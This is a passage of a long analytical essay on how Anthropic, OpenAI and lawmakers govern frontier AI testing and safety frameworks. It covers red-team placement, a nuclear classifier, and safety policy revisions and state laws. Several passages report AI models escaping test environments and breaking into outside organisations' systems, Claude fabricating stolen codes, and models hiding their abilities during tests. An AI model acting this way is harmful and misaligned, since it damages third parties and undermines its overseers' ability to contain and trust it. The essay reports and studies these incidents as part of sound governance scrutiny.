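The team runs thousands of tests, which Anthropic uses to apply its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The results affect releases. In 2025, after the team's assessments, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protection against theft of the model and against questions about weapons, calling this a "precautionary and provisional action".

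The testing team's work has had a political side almost from the beginning. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which described the company's national-security testing, cited Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and testing commitments that the White House had announced five days earlier. Graham studied economics, earned a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford and spent two years advising Britain's prime minister on science and technology. He has led the team since November 2022, according to the biography he gave Congress as a witness (Graham, 2025).

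### Under the policy department

Anthropic's job advertisements, like Goldman's account, placed the team in the Policy organisation. Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to technical leaders. One of those teams, Safeguards, works on getting Claude to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Comparable testers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also sat closer to research and security.

Clark told Goldman that the placement was a "very intentional decision". He wanted the team to produce evidence for the company's choices and for public debate, and its brief included publicising its findings. In August 2025 the team launched its own blog, and one of its researchers, Keane Lucas, spoke at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, about Claude's results in hacking contests.

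The testers had a boss who already knew which officials to call, but he also wanted certain laws, and test results were his best argument for them. Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia University and studies red teaming, told Goldman that a red team's position in a company shapes its incentives. She thought the position of Anthropic's team probably gave the company leverage in Washington, and that it showed "how security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Clark expected the team's work to lead eventually to a much larger market for AI, though he said safety was the main motive.

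Anthropic told the White House that it expected "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027". Clark said this prediction came directly from the team's new tests, including long hacking tasks on which scores kept rising. He trusted the scores because Anthropic had never published the tests, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Keeping tests secret is good scientific practice, but it also means that officials who receive the forecast cannot check it unless the company shows them the tests.

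The trend continued. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half in March 2025 and 12-hour tasks a year later. Clark had read his private evidence correctly, but an official hearing his account in September 2025 had no way to check it.

### The nuclear-weapons classifier

The best argument for keeping testers near people who deal with government comes from nuclear weapons work. A private company cannot easily find out whether its model gives away nuclear secrets, because its staff are not allowed to know them. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the country's nuclear weapons within the US Department of Energy, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed nobody had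 used a frontier model in a top-secret environment before. According to Goldman, the models did not give away sensitive nuclear information.

After a year of these tests, Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into worrying and harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators, signs that separate an attempt to develop a weapon from a question about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams then turned the list into a working classifier.

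The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented ones. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 test prompts (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes, and the two sides repeated the process.

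In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right. These figures also reveal roughly how many prompts were of each kind. The only errors were missed weapons queries, so if *p* is the share of weapons queries in the test:

0.052 × *p* = 0.038, which gives *p* ≈ 0.73

If the test used about 300 prompts, about 220 concerned weapons and only about 80 were harmless. Eighty is a small sample for concluding that the classifier doesn't flag innocent users. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless question in fifty would have about a one in five chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Harmless questions also far outnumber attempts to build a bomb among Claude's real users, which raises the same problem of false alarms as OpenAI's detector for GPT-2.

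Anthropic wrote that the test suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate discussion, but then reported that it had flagged conversations that were only about the news, after events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the headlines. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, recognised that these were harmless. The classifier also caught real tests of Claude by Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. By then Anthropic was applying the classifier to a percentage of Claude's traffic, but it gave no detection rate for real use.

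Policy staff clearly strengthened the technical work here. The government's nuclear experts were the ones who understood the danger, and they could correct the classifier as Anthropic built it. Anthropic wrote that the hardest part was bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company, not the technical work. However, outsiders cannot inspect the risk indicators, so they must trust the accuracy figures from two partners who both wanted the project to succeed.

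The case is less helpful for deciding which department testers should belong to. The Frontier Red Team was part of the policy organisation at the time, and Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* refers readers to that team's blog for the details. "Policy" in Anthropic's credits could therefore mean testers, government specialists or both. The Safeguards team reported to technical leaders and still took part, so teams evidently did not need the same boss to work on the project together.

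### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Clark published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, quoted Clark's post about it on X and accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also reported Sacks's claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

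Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei also rejected the accusation and stressed what he had in common with Vice President JD Vance. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company as well (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

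Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had said this before Sacks did. He accused Amodei of trying to "control the entire industry" by scaring lawmakers into passing rules that would hurt Anthropic's rivals. Amodei called the accusation "an outrageous lie".

Agreeing with the administration on many subjects does not answer Sacks, because a company can agree with a government about power stations and still want a law that burdens its competitors. Sacks claims that the fear is exaggerated and that Anthropic wants regulation because it would help Anthropic. Testing can settle the first claim, at least in part. In the posts that Pietsch reported, Sacks did not dispute any particular test result. The second claim could be true even if every Frontier Red Team measurement is accurate, since a large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a startup cannot.

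Anthropic's legislative aims have been more complicated than Sacks suggested. In October 2026, a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company behind a "state regulatory frenzy" would be unlikely to want Congress to override the resulting laws. But a critic who suspects regulatory capture could reply that such a company would want a single national law that it had drafted itself.

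Clark signed the essay, ran the dealings with legislators and managed the people who tested for danger, so Anthropic could not point to testers who were independent of its lobbying. Nobody has shown that he changed or exaggerated a test result.

### The Anthropic Institute

On 11 March 2026 Anthropic announced that the Frontier Red Team would join two other research teams in a new Anthropic Institute. Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Clark gave up public policy to lead the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. Field reports in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the Institute started with about 30 people and that Clark expected the number to double every year.

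Its founding hires included Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, who leads work on AI and the rule of law, and Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined after leaving over OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

Sarah Heck, previously Anthropic's head of external affairs, took over Public Policy. She had earlier worked at the payments company Stripe and at the White House National Security Council. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026) reported that she answers to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that the team dealing with the federal government includes registered lobbyists from both parties. Anthropic told Field that the policy team had tripled in 2025. Axios wrote in March 2026 that Anthropic "is tripling" the team, which may refer to the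 same growth or to a second round.

| Work | Until March 2026 | Since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Clark, in the policy organisation | Clark, in the Anthropic Institute |
| Legislation and lobbying | Clark, in the policy organisation | Heck, in Public Policy, under Daniela Amodei |
| Getting Claude to refuse harmful requests | Safeguards, under technical leaders | No change announced |

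The person responsible for winning votes for a bill therefore no longer manages the testers whose findings might persuade legislators. The Institute's economists, unlike OpenAI's, also work outside the department that lobbies.

The two sides still have many connections. Clark ran policy for more than five years and knows what his successor needs. The Institute is meant to address the public, and it has been hiring analysts to "broadcast our work to the world". Anthropic says on its web page *Frontier Red Team*, under the heading "Bridging research and policy", that the researchers turn technical findings into evidence for decision-makers. It has also advertised for a technical policy lead to connect Policy, the Frontier Red Team and three other departments with government safety institutes and third-party evaluators. Such contact is useful but does not give Heck authority over the tests.

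Clark told Field that the main reason for the move was the pace of AI progress. He did not present it as a way to protect the testers' independence. Looking back on 2025, he felt he had spent more time on policy matters such as SB 53, California's AI transparency law, than on subjects like AI research and development. He had been thinking about a role like this since November. The announcement came days after Anthropic sued the US government for blacklisting it, but Clark said the dispute had not directly changed the research plans.

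Field also asked what would happen if the Institute found something that made the company look bad. Clark answered that Anthropic's founders have "similar values" about disclosure and that the company is a public benefit corporation, which lets it pursue aims other than profit. He said that he and Dario Amodei had agreed the week before that transparency was important, even if it brought bad publicity. He did not name a rule that would let a researcher publish against the founders' wishes.

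Clark also argued that publishing is good for business. He said customers "tend to buy trust" and that Anthropic regards its safety research as "not a cost center but a profit center". This gives the company a reason to keep funding the Institute, but a weaker reason to publish findings that reduce trust. The Institute has no fixed share of computing power. Anthropic reserves some for training its largest models and allots the rest week by week according to what seems most important, an arrangement in which Clark did not expect conflicts.

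### What the Institute has published

Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda on 7 May. It covers the spread of AI through the economy, new threats and how to withstand them, AI in everyday use, and AI that speeds up AI research. Questions for the Frontier Red Team include whether AI will favour attackers over defenders in hacking and biology. Anthropic wrote that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes" and that its work should increasingly inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body charged with keeping the company's actions in humanity's long-term interest. The agenda does not guarantee that the trust will receive findings directly, which would give them an audience beyond the executives.

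Anthropic gave the agenda to Axios before publishing it. That week, Clark estimated a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

*When AI builds itself*, an Institute report, gave some of the evidence behind such forecasts, including previously unreleased data from Anthropic. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's software. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Institute warned that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it is based on lines of code and does not account for quality.

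The Institute was just as careful with a test of research judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in the wrong direction, showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent. The Institute had deliberately chosen moments when the human could have done better, so the contest was not fair, and the report says this next to the numbers, where a journalist or legislator reading it will see the warning.

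The economists and social scientists have also given outsiders some means of checking them. In July, Anthropic committed $200 million to outside research on how society can prepare for AI's economic effects, in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), published in August, describes a trial in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude use and analyzed data that Anthropic collected for them. The company admitted that analyses by AI developers often answer the developer's questions rather than those of outside researchers.

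In September the economists published a model of the American economy up to 2030. In its mildest scenario, AI does 4 per cent of the economy's tasks and output is 1.6 per cent larger than it would otherwise be. In the fastest-growth scenarios, white-collar workers face the greatest disruption, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Anthropic did not say which scenario was most likely. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) still named Clark as the Institute's head.

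Gizmodo's *Anthropic builds model to predict economy in 2030* mocked the economists for leaving out the possibility that everyone dies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just put the odds of AI killing all humans over the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The omission is defensible, because an economic model is of little use for studying extinction. But an official who hears only from the economists will get a much calmer picture of AI's risks than one who hears from Hubinger.

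### Findings that hurt the company

Anthropic has published damaging findings. On 30 July 2026, its Frontier Red Team reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The models had reached the internet from test environments or while interacting with them. Like the warning about GPT-2, the report advertised the models' abilities, but it also showed that Anthropic had failed to contain its tests and that other organisations had suffered as a result.

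Anthropic reported quickly but was slow to start its review, which began only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evidence was already in Anthropic's records and might have gone unexamined for longer without OpenAI's disclosure.

The team has also published results that make Claude look weak, which suggests that it isn't only trying to frighten legislators. In his DEF CON talk, Lucas described how Claude, when overwhelmed during hacking contests, started musing about the philosophy of security or made up the secret codes it was supposed to steal.

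The Alignment team, which is outside the Institute and not under Clark, also publishes bad news. In October 2026 it released a report on unintended things Claude had done in tests and inside the company, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists that report first. This makes it harder to credit the policy department, or the Institute that replaced it, with the company's openness.

Publishing a finding may hurt Anthropic's business less than acting on it. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Goldman that the test of Anthropic's seriousness would be whether it puts business second when its policy team raises a legitimate national-security concern. Some evidence suggests that it does. When the red team could not establish whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic held the model back for ten days, according to Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare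 in a hotel room*. In November 2026 the company delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking, and Amodei said that he might extend the delay. Along with the delay, the company called for federal pauses in AI training, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Clark told Field that the Institute would study people's emotional dependence on AI, partly by having Claude interview users. This may be a harder test than research on weapons or hacking. If the researchers find that Claude makes some customers lonelier, the result will not make the model look powerful or help Heck's department argue for any of the priorities that Anthropic listed for it in March, from export controls to energy prices.

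## How safety frameworks passed from researchers' documents to legal duties

A worrying test result obliges a company to act only if a rule links that result to an action. Since 2023, frontier developers have written such rules in their frontier safety frameworks. People who worked on AI risk developed the idea, and companies adopted it voluntarily. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now expect the largest developers to have a framework, so lawyers, lobbyists and attorneys general also have a stake in the wording.

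### From a dangerous ability to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its rules on biological and chemical weapons illustrate how a framework works.

The dangerous ability is helping someone make such a weapon. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, enough help to create a known threat. The help must be "meaningful" compared with what the tools of 2021 offered. A model reaches the second threshold, Critical, if it could help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, or could make a weapon from start to finish without human help.

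OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that might reach a threshold, with questions on five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. It decides in advance which score suggests that a model may have reached the threshold. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts, can then check whether the score is a good guide.

A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. OpenAI may train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what people ask, or give access only to users it trusts. It must also protect the model against theft. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough.

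The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the reports on tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, because they cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Words such as "meaningful" leave a lot of room for judgement. Two honest people could disagree about whether the same test scores show that a model crosses a threshold, so it matters who writes the threshold and who interprets it.

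### The voluntary years

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked with the third-party evaluator METR to develop the idea of safety frameworks and pitch it to companies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls three goals. The first was to get companies to work harder on safeguards by making it embarrassing to miss their own published standards. The second was to let regulators later adopt whatever practices had worked. The third was to bring people closer to agreement on how dangerous the models were.

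METR's first post on the idea suggested an escape clause that would let a company keep building more capable models if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to stop them. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document", and Google DeepMind later adopted its own framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to develop and publish frameworks for managing severe risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. Governments could now hold the companies to that promise, though breaking it carried no penalty.

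After California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts to recommend how to regulate frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The group's work informed SB 53, which Anthropic (2025) endorsed on 8 September and which became law that month. New York passed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and later amended it to resemble California's law. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, which OpenAI had endorsed, on 6 July 2026.

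### What the laws make companies write

The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Two law firms' guides compare the laws: Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The figure for California's penalty comes from TensorFeed.

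| Law | Write and publish | Outside audit | Maximum penalty, including for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A framework; a report before releasing each new model | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A framework; a report before releasing each new model | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
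| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 (framework and audits from January 2028) | A framework; a report before releasing each new model | Every year, with a published summary | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws prohibit companies from making false statements that are materially misleading about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks. Mistakes made in good faith are exempt.

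Illinois lists ten topics that a framework must address, including risk thresholds and protection against model theft. None of the three states sets the thresholds itself. A company decides what counts as too dangerous, publishes that decision and then has a legal duty to follow it.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must write a safety and security framework, publish a summary of it, report on each covered model, and keep the framework and reports up to date. The Code sets no fines, but under the AI Act the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving misleading information in response to a Commission request.

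### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the dangers in its 2023 framework. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the Critical threshold was content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief. OpenAI removed the persuasion category on 15 April 2025.

Under the new version, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not meet these criteria and cited its definition of severe harm, but did not address each criterion. That definition largely rules out persuasion, because propaganda that swings an election may do great damage without causing thousands of deaths or a measurable economic loss.

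OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates misuse, and supports laws in Florida and California on tracing where AI content comes from. This moved the work from people who test models before release to people who enforce the terms of use and, in part, to people who deal with legislators. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe similarly told Goldman and Kahn, for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a "societal and regulatory issue".

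Oren Etzioni, who had praised the gradual release of GPT-2, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said it ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. A safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously, thought the decision was reasonable. He argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a weapon.

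The difficulty of testing is a better argument than the one OpenAI made, but it does not explain why the company dropped persuasion from the framework altogether. The same revision created "research categories" for abilities that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously. OpenAI put five abilities there, including a model's ability to hide what it can do during tests, and could have added persuasion.

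The other disputed clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

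OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous model is freely available elsewhere. Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that the clause foreshadows a race to the bottom and that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said the race was already speeding up.

The conditions would stop two companies with the same clause from using it to undercut each other, because each would have to remain the more careful of the two. But both could lower their standards in response to a less careful third company, as long as each stayed a little above it. OpenAI would also judge whether it had met its own conditions.

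Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that OpenAI had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose), a change that got less attention. He was glad overall that the company had updated the document, but wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to models that might act against their makers inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

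OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the changes as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

The framework names no authors. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had recently stopped leading the Preparedness team, was closely involved in preparing the framework. The spokesperson also said that Sandhini Agarwal led the Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's procedure, that group reviews changes to the framework, and the chief executive or his designee approves them. OpenAI has not disclosed who proposed removing persuasion or whether its global affairs team took part.

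### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy had an "if-then" structure. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to put matching safeguards in place, and if it could not, it had to pause. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for AI that could automate AI research, for instance by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The policy recommends that all developers of such AI make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central records of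 all critical development work, test Claude's behaviour and publish the findings.

Because the recommendation describes a result and the plan is mostly a list of activities, Anthropic could complete every item in the plan and still fall short of the standard it recommends to everyone.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not weaken the protections it already had. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from all its models together. Internal experts draft them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve them. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit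 Trust must also approve the report.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" in testing. Claude now passes most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But even a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk is high, and by the time such trials finish, stronger models are available. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that a company cannot meet the hardest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

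Anthropic's revision has a named lead, unlike OpenAI's. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and advised the Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new policy. He is neither a tester nor a lobbyist, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board can approve them after consulting the trust.

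Karnofsky's account differs in emphasis from Anthropic's. He wrote that the main purpose of the revision was to fix design flaws, and that the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery. One flaw was the "distortive pressure" the old policy put on risk assessment. If a company would have to stop for years once a model was found to have crossed a line, everyone who interprets the test has a reason to find that it has not. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, instead cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

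Critics replied in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. A third objected that hardly anyone had mentioned the money that Anthropic's leaders, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to make. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments.

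Karnofsky answered that he had always expected big changes and had written about escape clauses since 2023. He accepted that the complaints about promises probably had some truth to them, but was surprised at how few people could say who had promised what. He also conceded in his post that the old policy easily gave the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

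The policy always allowed revision, but METR's escape clause would have required Anthropic to declare that its work was no longer safe before going ahead. Anthropic avoided this by rewriting the policy before it reached that point. Part of the duty survives, because the company must still acknowledge in its Risk Reports when it thinks a model poses a serious risk, even if other companies' models are just as risky.

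Not all later changes have loosened the policy. Anthropic's version history (2026) records that in April the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. An earlier revision, in May 2025, loosened it by amending a footnote so that a stricter security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated employees. Anthropic first had to meet that standard the same month.

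### Who holds OpenAI's frameworks now

OpenAI changed who was in charge of its framework in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left when the safety teams moved into research, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

OpenAI denied an August report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. A spokesperson said that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI self-improvement. Both sides agree that the work is now divided by subject, but they disagree about whether what remains is still a team.

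Dividing the work puts each risk assessment closer to the engineers who can act on it, but makes it less clear who can tell the chief executive that a model should not be released. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. The Next Web reported that OpenAI slowed the model down but had not said who made the decision.

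OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. It is the company's official framework under California's law and its public summary under the EU Code. The list of those who may propose changes includes the safety advisers, the heads of safety systems and Preparedness, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel, but not global affairs. The legal department, not the department that looks after the first framework, oversees the process and determines which updates are required.

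The legal document is stricter in some ways. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also brings back the danger that OpenAI dropped in 2025, now called "harmful manipulation".

The regulation led OpenAI to restore manipulation as a category, but not to restore the test for it. OpenAI sets out three levels of ability for each of hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It repeats its view that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

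### Edelman's argument

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, spent decades studying how companies responded to American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not explain in detail how employers had to comply. Companies devised their own measures, such as anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures as protection against lawsuits, and more companies adopted them.

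Edelman argued that judges then came to interpret the law according to the procedures companies had invented. At first judges only mentioned a complaint procedure. Later they considered it relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, and eventually many accepted its existence as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the content of the law comes from inside the organisations the law is supposed to control.

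The main evidence is a 2011 study by Edelman and four colleagues. They analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that this kind of deference increased over time. Judges deferred most when the people suing had little clout and when the case depended on features of the employer that a court could not observe directly. The study shows that judges stopped checking the procedures, but it does not establish how many were useless.

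Much of this fits frontier AI. Companies wrote the frameworks first, and Anthropic says that the principles behind them helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. Regulators can't see for themselves how dangerous a model is, and Edelman found the most deference in that situation. The process is continuing. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress build a federal law on the state ones, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In July, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, publicly supported the state laws, whose rules had begun as researchers' documents. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented the three laws as moving the country "toward a common baseline".

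The state AI laws leave more to companies than the Civil Rights Act did in Edelman's cases. The Act banned discrimination itself, so a company with a perfect complaint procedure could still lose if it had discriminated. The state AI laws set no limit on how dangerous a released model may be. A company can meet most of their requirements by publishing a weak framework on the required topics, following it and describing the risks honestly.

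The comparison is less damning in other respects. The idea of safety frameworks came partly from METR, which does not sell AI models. The idea's supporters said from the beginning that they wanted governments to turn it into regulation, so nobody had to bring it into the law covertly. Edelman studied decades of court decisions, and the AI laws are too new to have produced a similar record.

### Whether legal force prevents a quiet retreat

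Defenders of these laws usually argue that a company's own rules are still worth enforcing. When Anthropic published its framework for California, it argued that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report that their company is ignoring its framework.

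This would help technical staff. A tester who objects to skipping a test can now say skipping it would be illegal, which may carry more weight with an executive than saying it would be unwise. A duty to explain would make retreats like OpenAI's change to the testing of fine-tuned models harder to miss.

But the duty applies only to the framework required by law, and both companies keep a separate voluntary one. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a different document. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this. Anthropic voluntarily announced the change and explained it at length.

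Legal force may encourage companies to promise less, because a lawyer who knows that the state can penalise a broken promise has good reason to write a softer one. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that if a model needs deeper testing, it "will work with third-parties" when feasible. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which is almost impossible to violate.

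The fines are also small for companies of this size. The Next Web put OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit by a state attorney general would probably cost the company more than the fine.

Illinois's audits could make a bigger difference, because from 2028 an outside auditor will examine the evidence each year. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the state can request the full report. But an auditor who checks whether a company complied with its own framework could report full compliance even if the framework requires very little.

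## Meta's public-policy staff and the rules for its chatbots

Meta wrote its most detailed chatbot rules for its own staff and contractors, unlike the frontier safety frameworks that companies publish. In August 2025 Reuters reported that these rules let chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and that Meta's public-policy staff were among those who had approved them. Emails that came out in a lawsuit five months later show that policy staff were also among those who objected to romantic chatbots, which suggests that lobbyists had not overruled the people who understood the danger.

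### The Content Risk Standards

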